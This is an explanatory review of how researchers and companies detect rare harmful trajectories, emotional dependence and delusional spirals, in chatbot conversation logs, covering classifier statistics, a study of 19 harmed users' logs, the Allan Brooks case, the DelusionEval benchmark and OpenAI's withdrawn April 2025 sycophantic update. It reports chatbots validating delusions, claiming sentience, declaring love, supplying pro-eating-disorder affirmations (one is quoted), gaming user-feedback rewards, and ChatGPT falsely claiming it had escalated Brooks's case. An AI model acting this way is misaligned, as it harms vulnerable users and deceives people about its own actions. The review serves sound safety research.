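# Detecting rare harmful conversation trajectories in chatbot deployment data

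## What is being looked for and why it is hard to find

Some people who use AI chatbots heavily become emotionally dependent on them or develop false beliefs that the chatbot encourages. This happens over days or weeks and across many conversations, most of them unremarkable. Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), have records of those conversations, and both the companies and outside researchers have begun to search such records for signs of harm. They want to know how many people are affected and, in some cases, who they are. Their methods come largely from epidemiology and machine learning, and their descriptions of harm come largely from psychiatry.

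In an invented example, a bookkeeper starts using a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas. In the second week he quarrels with his sister, pastes in her text message and asks whether it was unfair. The chatbot replies that his hurt makes sense. Two nights later he asks again, adding an older quarrel, and gets much the same answer. By the third week he writes mostly after midnight, and he mentions ignoring a friend's call because he would rather talk to the chatbot. In the fourth week he asks for a polite excuse for missing a weekend away, then for help with a note to his manager about a late report, and he wonders what he would do if the chatbot disappeared. A reviewer who drew any one of these exchanges at random would pass it, and would have to read the month in order to see him withdraw from his sister, then his friends, then his job.

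The details are realistic. The unanswered call and the fear of the chatbot disappearing come from a script in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) for a simulated user who is growing dependent. The repeated question about a quarrel resembles an example in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), where each reply is acceptable and the concern is the direction of the whole exchange. The path from practical use to personal questions to withdrawal recurs in the press and court accounts reviewed in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026).

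### Dependence, delusion and "AI psychosis"

A user history is all of one account's conversations, in order. A trajectory is how those conversations change over time, within a single conversation or across many. Li and colleagues also use the word to include changes in the user's own experience and behaviour, and they point out that the stored history records only part of that.

Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot, or need for it, that displaces relationships or duties or reduces well-being. These harms matter more than how fond the user is of the chatbot, since many people are fond of one without being worse off, and some feel less lonely after using one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a similar distinction between healthy engagement and exclusive attachment at the expense of other people, obligations or the user's own welfare.

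A delusion is a fixed belief held despite contrary evidence. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up and confirm false beliefs together over a long exchange. The usually suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts. Chatbots become sycophantic because developers train them partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

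*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) defines the idea mathematically. A user is unsure about some yes-or-no fact and talks to a chatbot in rounds. In each round she states an opinion, the chatbot responds with information, and she revises her belief. The probability she gives to the false answer before round t is p(t). The conversation is a delusional spiral if p(t) rises with t, and a catastrophic one if p(t) reaches 1 − ε before round T, where T is the length of the conversation and ε is a small number that sets the threshold for certainty. If ε is 0.01, the user in a catastrophic spiral becomes 99% certain of something false. Even an "ideal Bayesian", a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, can spiral without any single round being dramatic. The definition is hard to apply to real conversations because p(t) is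 the user's private belief and can't be observed directly.

Newspapers mostly write about "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a syndrome, a clinically significant distortion of reality that appears mainly as delusions or hallucinations. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, observe that the accounts of chatbot users contain many delusions but far fewer hallucinations and little disordered thought. The label does not match any existing diagnostic category, and the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* states that it is not a clinical diagnosis. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open.

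John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, read the news about "AI psychosis" and expected a wave of patients that never came. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), he describes four things that the press term covers. The chatbot may set off psychosis in someone with no history of it, which he thinks is very rare. It may amplify an existing illness, or co-author a risky plan over many exchanges. Or it may only be the object of the delusion, as when someone who is developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers; taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. These distinctions make clinical sense, but they depend on medical history, which a chat log may not contain, so a company that finds delusional content will rarely be able to tell from the text what caused it.

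### Four units of counting

Harm in chat records can be measured per message, per conversation, per user in a given week or per user history, and the measured rate depends heavily on the unit chosen. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 regular users, each of whom writes 100 messages a week in 10 conversations. In any week two users are in trouble, and each writes five messages that show the problem, spread over two conversations. The problem then appears in 10 of 100,000 messages (0.01%), 4 of 10,000 conversations (0.04%) and 2 of 1,000 users (0.2%). If an episode lasts a little over five weeks and nobody has more than one, about 20 of the same 1,000 users will have had one over a year, which is 2% of user histories. The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, but both describe the same behaviour and a company could honestly publish either.

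Real data show the same pattern. OpenAI's published estimate of the rate of emotional attachment is five times as high per weekly user as per message. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of user messages and 100% of user histories. The second figure is 100% because they excluded logs without signs of delusion.

The unit a reviewer judges can also differ from the unit a company reports. For example, a company can label messages one by one and then report the share of users with at least one labelled message. This user-level figure still misses the bookkeeper, who never wrote a message that anyone would label. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that one conversation may contain faint signs of harmful intent, without which a request in a later conversation looks benign. *Measuring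 Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) similarly observes that a chatbot's affectionate or flattering replies may be harmless once but harmful when they repeat or escalate.

Safety tests have mostly examined single replies or short conversations. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) found in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that mental health tests for chatbots tend to grade the final reply, and that newer multi-turn tests tend to use about five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the mistake of concluding that a chatbot is safe for sustained use because a sample of its replies contained nothing unacceptable.

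An average-case metric, such as a mean satisfaction score, covers all users or conversations, so it barely changes when one user in a thousand gets much worse. A tail-case metric measures the number of worst-affected people or how badly they are affected.

### Classifiers and their errors

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of histories, so the search relies on classifiers, which are programs that label a message, a conversation or a user. A classifier is now often a language model with a prompt that describes what to look for. The table gives invented results for a fairly good classifier run on 100,000 users, of whom 100 have the condition.

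| | Has the condition | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of users with the condition, here 100 in 100,000 (0.1%). Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100 (80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 of 99,900 (1%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 80 of 1,079 (about 7%).

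Precision is only 7%, despite the 80% and 1% figures, because it depends on how common the condition is as well as on the classifier. If half the group had the condition, the same program with the same error rates would have a precision of about 99%. A developer who tests a classifier on a balanced set of examples will therefore see a much higher precision than it can reach on ordinary traffic.

### Counting people and finding people

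Prevalence estimation estimates how many people are affected without identifying them, while case-finding identifies particular affected people so that someone can help them. The two are easy to confuse because both may start from the same classifier.

Public health has long experience of the difference. To learn how far HIV had spread, health agencies tested blood left over from other tests, usually for syphilis, after permanently removing whatever tied a sample to a patient. They did not ask for consent, because testing only volunteers would have biased the sample. Rennie, Turner and colleagues (2009), in *Conducting Unlinked Anonymous HIV Surveillance in Developing Countries*, report that Britain ran five million such tests without one breach of confidentiality. Because the samples were anonymous, nobody could tell patients their results. Rennie and colleagues also describe two midwives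 at a testing site who knew which woman's blood had tested positive. They breached the protocol by passing her name to a local care organisation because they thought she needed help.

Officials considered it acceptable to count people with HIV without telling them their results while there was no effective treatment. This became harder to defend as treatment improved. *Routine feedback of test results to participants in clinic- and survey-based surveillance* (Baggaley, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reports that some experts still wanted to let people take part without learning their result, since people who already know they have HIV may otherwise stay away and distort the count. But an international meeting in 2014 concluded that surveillance programmes should work towards routinely returning results.

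Counting cases and finding them require different data. A count can use a random sample with the account names removed, and it can be accurate even with a poor classifier if the company knows the classifier's error rates. In the table, the classifier flags 1.079% of users. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate (0.79) gives the true rate of 0.1%. The same correction doesn't help with case-finding, because it can't show which users are the 999 flagged by mistake. The company also has to score every account and keep the link to the person. Errors in a count mislead the public or the company's managers, while errors in case-finding lead the company to intrude on people who are fine or miss people in trouble.

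Trajectories make this division somewhat less clear. Even to count them, a company has to keep each person's conversations together and in order, and a month of conversations can be enough to identify someone without a name.

Flagging a conversation is also closer to screening than to diagnosis. *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* defines screening as the presumptive identification of a condition in people who seem well, with further evaluation for those who test positive. A hospital can call a patient back for that evaluation, but a chatbot company often has only more text to examine.

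### Rarity, privacy and harm outside the log

Rarity makes detection hard mainly because chatbots have so many users. ChatGPT has about 900 million a week. If one in a thousand had the condition, that would be 900,000 people, and the classifier in the table would correctly flag 720,000 of them and wrongly flag about nine million others. Lowering the false-positive rate usually means setting a stricter threshold, which lowers recall. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It adds that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the published number substantially.

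Protecting privacy makes detection harder, because the evidence is in the most personal things people write. Li and colleagues want companies to monitor trajectories, but warn that this can require sensitive history and must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. As a partial remedy, Akpinar and colleagues label only the chatbot's replies, so human annotators see much less of the user's own text. OpenAI keeps short, temporary notes on earlier warning signs for use in later conversations, though as of May 2026 it did so for suicide, self-harm and violence, and not for dependence or delusion. Both approaches also discard information that a detector might need.

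A last obstacle would remain even with perfect classifiers and no privacy limits, because much of the harm happens outside the chat. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Isolation appeared in 57% of the reports, the breakdown of a relationship in 33% and the loss of a job in 17%. These people sought out a place to report harm, so the percentages cannot be generalised to all users, but they do show that most of what to look for is outside the transcript. Micky Small, whose story opens CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, waited for the soulmate on a beach. Telemetry, the data that companies automatically collect about how people use a product, covers messages, times and session lengths, but not what happens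 in users' marriages.

Users cannot always provide the missing information themselves. In the 185 reports, relatives and friends mentioned loss of insight, meaning that the user no longer recognised that something was wrong, more often than users did, by 38 percentage points. This may be partly because relatives report the more severe cases, but one would also expect people with delusions to lack insight. The difference weakens any plan that relies on asking users how they are.

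The text also does not give a reliable view of the person's state of mind. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, written mostly by psychiatrists and psychosis researchers, draws on clinical experience to argue that two people can write similar things in very different states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. A user who stops writing may have recovered or may be in hospital, and the log looks the same either way. This also undermines the numbers in the table above, because recall is the share of true cases that are detected, and a company that sees only text does not know which cases are true. The paper proposes asking people about their certainty and sleep after conversations and, with their consent, linking transcripts to health records. For now, researchers have both the full text and some knowledge of what happened to the person in only a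 handful of cases, nearly all from users or families who came forward.

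## Nineteen chat histories of people who became deluded

In March 2026, a team led by Stanford researcher Jared Moore released the first detailed study of such records, using the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Moore had earlier tested chatbots on simulated users, and he told the news site Futurism that studying real users' data seemed like the natural next step.

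From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey in which people could describe their experience and upload their logs. More logs, with identifying details already removed, came from the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists who had investigated some of the cases also referred participants, and their reporting supported the accounts in the logs. The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, files they could not parse and logs without signs of delusion. They had no diagnoses for the participants, only four of whom gave their age and sex.

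The 19 logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The largest log has 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, and the smallest has 125. Eleven logs have timestamps, and these cover between about one and three years. Half of all the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, while the longest had 5,067, so even in these histories a reviewer who drew a conversation at random would usually get a short one. Of the 14 people who supplied more than one conversation, 12 had their longest one in the first half of their history.

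Several users started with ordinary requests. One asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another fell in love with a recurring character while writing a screenplay. Nine logs contain pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and nine contain discussions of whether the AI is sentient. Six contain rituals, such as a greeting one user devised to check that the chatbot was still the same one. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees had to die, and then died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

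### From messages to labels

The researchers read samples of every log and three logs in full, listed 53 things that seemed worth tracking, and over several rounds cut the list to 28, which they call codes. Each code describes something a single message can do. For example, a user's message may express a delusional belief or complain of isolation, and a chatbot's message may claim sentience, declare love or discourage self-harm.

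Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then labelled the messages. For each code, it received one message, with the three before it as context, and returned a score from 0 (no match) to 10 (a perfect match). The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most codes, but required 9 for those about self-harm and violence and for a few others, to reduce false flags. The model never received more than four messages at once, so it could not recognise a trajectory; someone has to put the labels in order afterwards to see one.

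To check the labels, the team had three people judge each of 560 messages, 20 per code, without seeing the model's answer. The model matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .566 between the model and the human majority and .613 among the humans. The model therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, partly because the judgements are hard.

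The 77.9% agreement comes from a sample in which half the messages had already been flagged by the model. The other 280 were drawn at random from the logs. On those, the model matched the human majority 87.1% of the time, but 225 of the 244 matches were messages that both judged to lack the code. The human majority agreed with only 19 of the model's 49 flags, a precision of 39%, compared with 61% for the whole sample. The model also missed 6 of the 25 messages that the human majority flagged, a recall of 76%. Most codes are uncommon in random messages from these logs and rarer still in ordinary traffic, where precision would be even lower.

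Two of the researchers read every message flagged for the most serious codes. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%), and used only the confirmed ones in their analysis. This check could not find suicidal messages that the model had missed, so 69 is a minimum.

### Patterns that a detector could use

The table shows how often some of the codes appeared and how many of the model's flags the human raters upheld in the validation sample. The percentages are averages of the participants' individual rates, so the person with 125 messages counts as much as the person with 121,415.

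| Code | Average share of messages | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
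| User expresses romantic interest in the chatbot | 5.8% of user messages | 9 of 12 |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% of user messages | 9 of 10 |

With so few checked messages per code, the last column is only a rough guide, but it separates the more promising signals from the rest. Affirmation is easy to recognise, but chatbots affirm almost everybody. Grand significance, such as a chatbot telling a user that an idea will be worth billions, seems much more specific to delusion, but the raters rejected most of the flags for it. Claims of sentience look the most useful because they were frequent in these logs, the model recognised them reliably, and they come from the chatbot, whose behaviour a company can change.

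The user's delusional beliefs, which are closest to the condition itself, were harder to label. The raters rejected 4 of the model's 12 flags and found delusion in 2 of the 8 messages it had not flagged. The true share of delusional messages could therefore be well above or below 15.5%.

The paper reports two other results inconsistently. It puts the number of users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at all 19 in one passage and 15 in another. Its table of frequencies supports 15 as the number of users with more than four such messages. The other four may have sent a few, but a quarter of the checked flags were wrong, so one or two flags in a log of thousands of messages are weak evidence. The paper also gives two rates for how often chatbots encouraged violence in response to violent thoughts, a third of cases in the introduction and a chart, and 17% in the main text. The chart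 gives 16.7% as the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence, so the main text may have mislabeled that figure, but no table settles it. Neither figure for encouragement is safe to use, because the raters upheld only 3 of 10 flags for a chatbot encouraging violence.

The codes also cluster. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds of the chatbot doing the same within three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds of it claiming sentience were 3.9 times. A detector could look for these combinations, which should be rarer in harmless chats than either sign alone. But the baseline pools all the logs, so part of each ratio may only reflect differences between users who had romantic conversations and users who did not.

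### Longer conversations and the question of cause

Moore and colleagues also asked whether some messages precede longer conversations. For each code they fitted the regression

log(Rₜ) = β₀ + β₁Aₜ + β₂fₜ + εₜ

Here Rₜ is the number of messages left in the conversation after message t, Aₜ is 1 if message t has the code and 0 if not, fₜ is the message's position as a fraction of the conversation's length, and εₜ is the error. Because the outcome is a logarithm, exp(β₁) is a ratio. A value of 2 means about twice as many messages follow a message with the code as follow one without it at the same relative position. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest from either side, and above 1.5 for a chatbot's claims of sentience.

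The regression shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. It can't show whether declarations of love keep people talking, although they may well do so. In a conversation of L messages, a message at fraction f has (1 − f)L messages after it, so two messages at the same fraction can have different numbers of messages after them only if their conversations differ in total length. A romantic message halfway through a conversation of 200 messages has 100 after it, and a practical one halfway through a conversation of 20 has 10, whether or not the romance had any effect.

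There are several possible reasons for that. The chatbot's affection may hold the user's attention. A user who is already attached may write both more romantically and at greater length. Or length may come first, if a chatbot's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. The analysis also compares different people, so the romantic users may simply have been the more talkative ones. The researchers adjusted their margins of error for similarity among one person's messages, but that adjustment does not rule this out. To separate these explanations, a company would have to vary the chatbot's behaviour at random and track the results, with protection for the users involved.

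The regression is also of limited use for early warning, because it relies on how far through the conversation a message comes, which nobody knows until the conversation has ended. A live detector would have to use the number of messages so far instead.

### No harmless histories for comparison

The study's main limitation is that every participant had been harmed. It can show how often a sign appears in harmful histories but not how often it appears in harmless ones, and a detector's precision depends on both. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a delusional spiral, and all of them have chatbots that claim to be sentient. If 5% of other users see such claims too, then among 100,000 users the sign flags 100 who are in a spiral and 4,995 who are not, a precision of 2%. If only 0.1% of other users see them, precision rises to 50%.

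Even the rates in harmful histories partly reflect the method. The researchers derived the codes from these same logs and excluded logs without delusions, so the codes should be expected to fit. They also recruited only people who were willing and able to report harm, which usually means that the person or their family had recognized that something was wrong. Someone who still believes the delusion has little reason to answer such a survey.

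Role-play and fiction are the most obvious sources of false alarms. A fantasy writer may discuss prophecies with a chatbot for months, and a user who enjoys romantic role-play may exchange declarations of love with it every night without believing any of them. The team told the labelling model to ignore fiction and jokes when looking for delusions, and revised its instructions many times to separate role-play from sincere statements. But it deliberately included role-play between the user and the chatbot in the romance codes. At least one participant began by generating fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters, so the early part of that log might look much like a novelist's.

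Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes describe what happened to their participants and cannot distinguish delusional logs from others. They recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a first filter before people read the logs. A proper test would apply the same codes to the chat histories of heavy users who came to no harm, including novelists, role-players and people who discuss religion. Outside researchers mostly lack access to those histories, which companies hold.

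### Allan Brooks and the classifiers

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner who later helped Moore's team find participants, shows what a company's own tools could have picked up. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly...*, reports that his conversation with ChatGPT lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Google's Gemini chatbot helped him break free of the belief.

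Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, obtained the transcript with Brooks's permission and audited it. He ran ChatGPT's messages through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released earlier that year. According to Futurism, they labelled more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had been able to detect the excessive validation but had left the signal "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI had not said whether it was using these classifiers on live conversations.

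These percentages show that existing tools could easily detect the chatbot's behaviour. But ChatGPT also agrees and praises a great deal in ordinary chats, and without percentages for those chats, we can't tell whether the tools would have distinguished Brooks from other users. His usage may have been more distinctive than any single message. He spent three hundred hours chatting in three weeks, or about 14 hours a day, which a company can see from session times without reading the chats. Some programmers may also keep a chatbot open all day, but considerably fewer users would have both such long hours and weeks of unbroken agreement from the chatbot.

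Brooks eventually identified himself. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks first asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI at once, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the case was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do any of this. ChatGPT also had no way to detect whether an automatic system had flagged anything. Such replies could reduce the number of reports a company receives, since a user who believes them has no reason to write to anyone else.

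Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological effects and offered the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes, with a suggestion to click the thumbs-down button on bad answers. He wrote a third time, with files of excerpts, and still received nothing that addressed the details.

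Adler has some sympathy with the support team, which handles an enormous number of messages and includes many people not trained to help users in crisis. Still, this was the easiest kind of case to find without a classifier, because the user had recognised the problem, described it accurately and offered the evidence. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

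### DelusionEval: turning the logs into a test

The Brooks audit and the 19 logs mostly concern older models. In August 2026 some of the same researchers published *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to put newer models in the same situations. They cut the transcripts of 18 users into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours from the original list, they looked for stretches where the behaviour was especially frequent, preferring those that made sense without earlier context. They then checked the candidates by hand and kept up to 50 per behaviour. This gave 677 test histories, 589 of them distinct, with about 19 messages each.

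In the test, a chatbot receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A second language model, GPT-5.1, judges whether the reply shows the behaviour. For the next message, the researchers return to the original transcript, so the tested chatbot's replies don't affect the rest of the conversation. The test therefore measures how a chatbot responds to a spiral already under way, but not whether it would have started one or let it get that far.

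The table gives results for some of the 16 models tested, which were current in spring 2026 except for the older GPT-4o. Each figure is the percentage of replies that showed the behaviour, in histories chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
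| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |

All the models endorsed delusions less often than the chatbots in the original transcripts, but much of that gap comes from how the transcripts were selected. The researchers chose stretches where the behaviour had occurred, so any second attempt would tend to show less of it. For example, GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions far less often when tested. The original chatbots may also have had instructions and memories of earlier conversations that the test leaves out. The differences between the tested models are more informative, and they are large.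 GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in about 1 reply in 80, and Grok 4.20 did so in 5 out of 8.

Newer and larger models were not consistently better. OpenAI's combined rate for the four delusion-related behaviours rose from 32% with GPT-4 Turbo to 50% with GPT-4o, then fell to 16% with GPT-5.4. Anthropic's large Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviours in 27% of replies, twice the rate of the small Haiku 4.5. A low score can also be misleading. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions, but it almost never discouraged self-harm either.

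Some of the behaviours are harmless in themselves, so the lack of comparisons is a problem here too. When a user in one history announced 30 days of sobriety, GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated them, and the judge gave the reply the highest possible score for positive affirmation, which the test counts as a form of sycophancy. Role-play also caused difficulties again. A larger Qwen model often justified its replies as creative writing in its reasoning text. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", then answered as a loving being with a mission, although the user was talking about travelling the world to spread the story.

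The most important result for detection is that GPT-5.4 behaved worse when more of the conversation preceded the same final messages. Moore and colleagues repeated the test on this model with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation placed before each history. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building behaviour by about 6, even after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. They found no clear effect on sycophancy. A safety test that uses short excerpts will therefore probably underestimate harmful behaviour in long conversations.

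The study covers only 18 users, so the results may reflect their particular delusions, although the main comparisons between models kept their direction when the team left out any one person. The team shares the short histories under a data use agreement, and other researchers have since run detectors on them. The team withholds the longer contexts because it cannot reliably remove identifying details from so much text. Outsiders therefore cannot test a detector on the long stretches of conversation that made GPT-5.4 behave worse.

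## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the limits of average scores

Companies can test a new model on some of their own users, which outside researchers cannot do. OpenAI did this in spring 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The results were favourable, and OpenAI released the update but withdrew it within days.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Bloomberg reported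 the exchange, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells it. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how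 people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. It compared the two groups' ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and those with the new version seemed to like it.

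The one warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

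The A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because thumbs-up ratings were part of both the training and the test. A model trained to get approval should get it whether or not the model is good for people. Users can approve of conversations that harm them, as Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations later found. Training on real users' ratings can also teach a model tricks for getting better ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, and the most heavily trained version began to overuse the phrase "bye, sending love!". The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

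After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to quantify and the A/B results look good. It promised to give more weight to expert testers, improve its offline and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. A year later, Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects.

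OpenAI's main mistake was failing to measure sycophancy, and averaging mattered less. Ordinary users noticed the flattery within two days, so even a simple average sycophancy score would probably have revealed it. An average is much less useful when a change has little effect on most users but badly affects a few. Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion came in May 2025, after OpenAI had restored a version that was more balanced in general.

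### Three summaries of the same harm

Suppose a company could give each of its n users a harm score H, where a higher score is worse. It could summarise the scores in at least three ways:

Mean = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

Share above a severity line c = (number of users with H > c) / n

Expected shortfall at fraction q = (sum of the k highest scores) / k, where k = qn

The mean is an average-case metric, and the other two are tail-case metrics. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the mean over the worst-affected fraction q of users. It comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst cases, and *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) applies it to AI. If q is 1, that fraction includes every user, so expected shortfall equals the mean. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*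 (2025) treats the mean and expected shortfall as members of one family, which differ only in how they weight each part of the distribution.

The table compares two invented versions of a chatbot. In version A, every user scores 1. In version B, 99.9% of users score 0.5 and the other 0.1% score 90.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.59 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of users above 50 | 0% | 0.1% |
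| Mean of the worst 5% | 1 | 2.29 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1 | 9.45 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 1 | 90 |

Version B is clearly better by its mean, and 999 users in 1,000 would agree. But among 500 million users, it leaves 500,000 with a score of 90. The share of users with that score could grow more than fivefold, to about 0.56%, before B's mean was as bad as A's. The 99th percentile also misses the badly affected users, because they all lie beyond it.

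The result also depends on the fraction chosen. *SHARP* (2026), a method for assessing social harms in language models' answers, uses the mean of the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety measure. For version B, the worst 5% of users average only 2.29, which does not look alarming. Ideally, a company would match the fraction to the rarity of the harm, but it seldom knows that rarity in advance, so it would do better to report the mean for several fractions.

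The share of users above a threshold is easier to explain than expected shortfall and needs only a yes-or-no judgement about each user, but it doesn't change if everyone above the threshold gets worse. Expected shortfall captures that change only if the scores can be treated as quantities, which would make two users at 45 as bad as one at 90. Few psychiatrists would accept that assumption for a scale of delusional thinking.

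### What it takes to see a tail effect

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta developed and A/B tested a series of chatbots for social conversation. Meta typically assigned 10% of traffic at random to the new model and 10% to the current one, and compared them over a week. It had separate safety checks, but its main measures of success were two averages: how regularly people used the chatbot, and how much they used it if they used it at all. Someone in a delusional spiral who chats for 14 hours a day, as Brooks did, would raise the second average and make the new model look slightly more successful.

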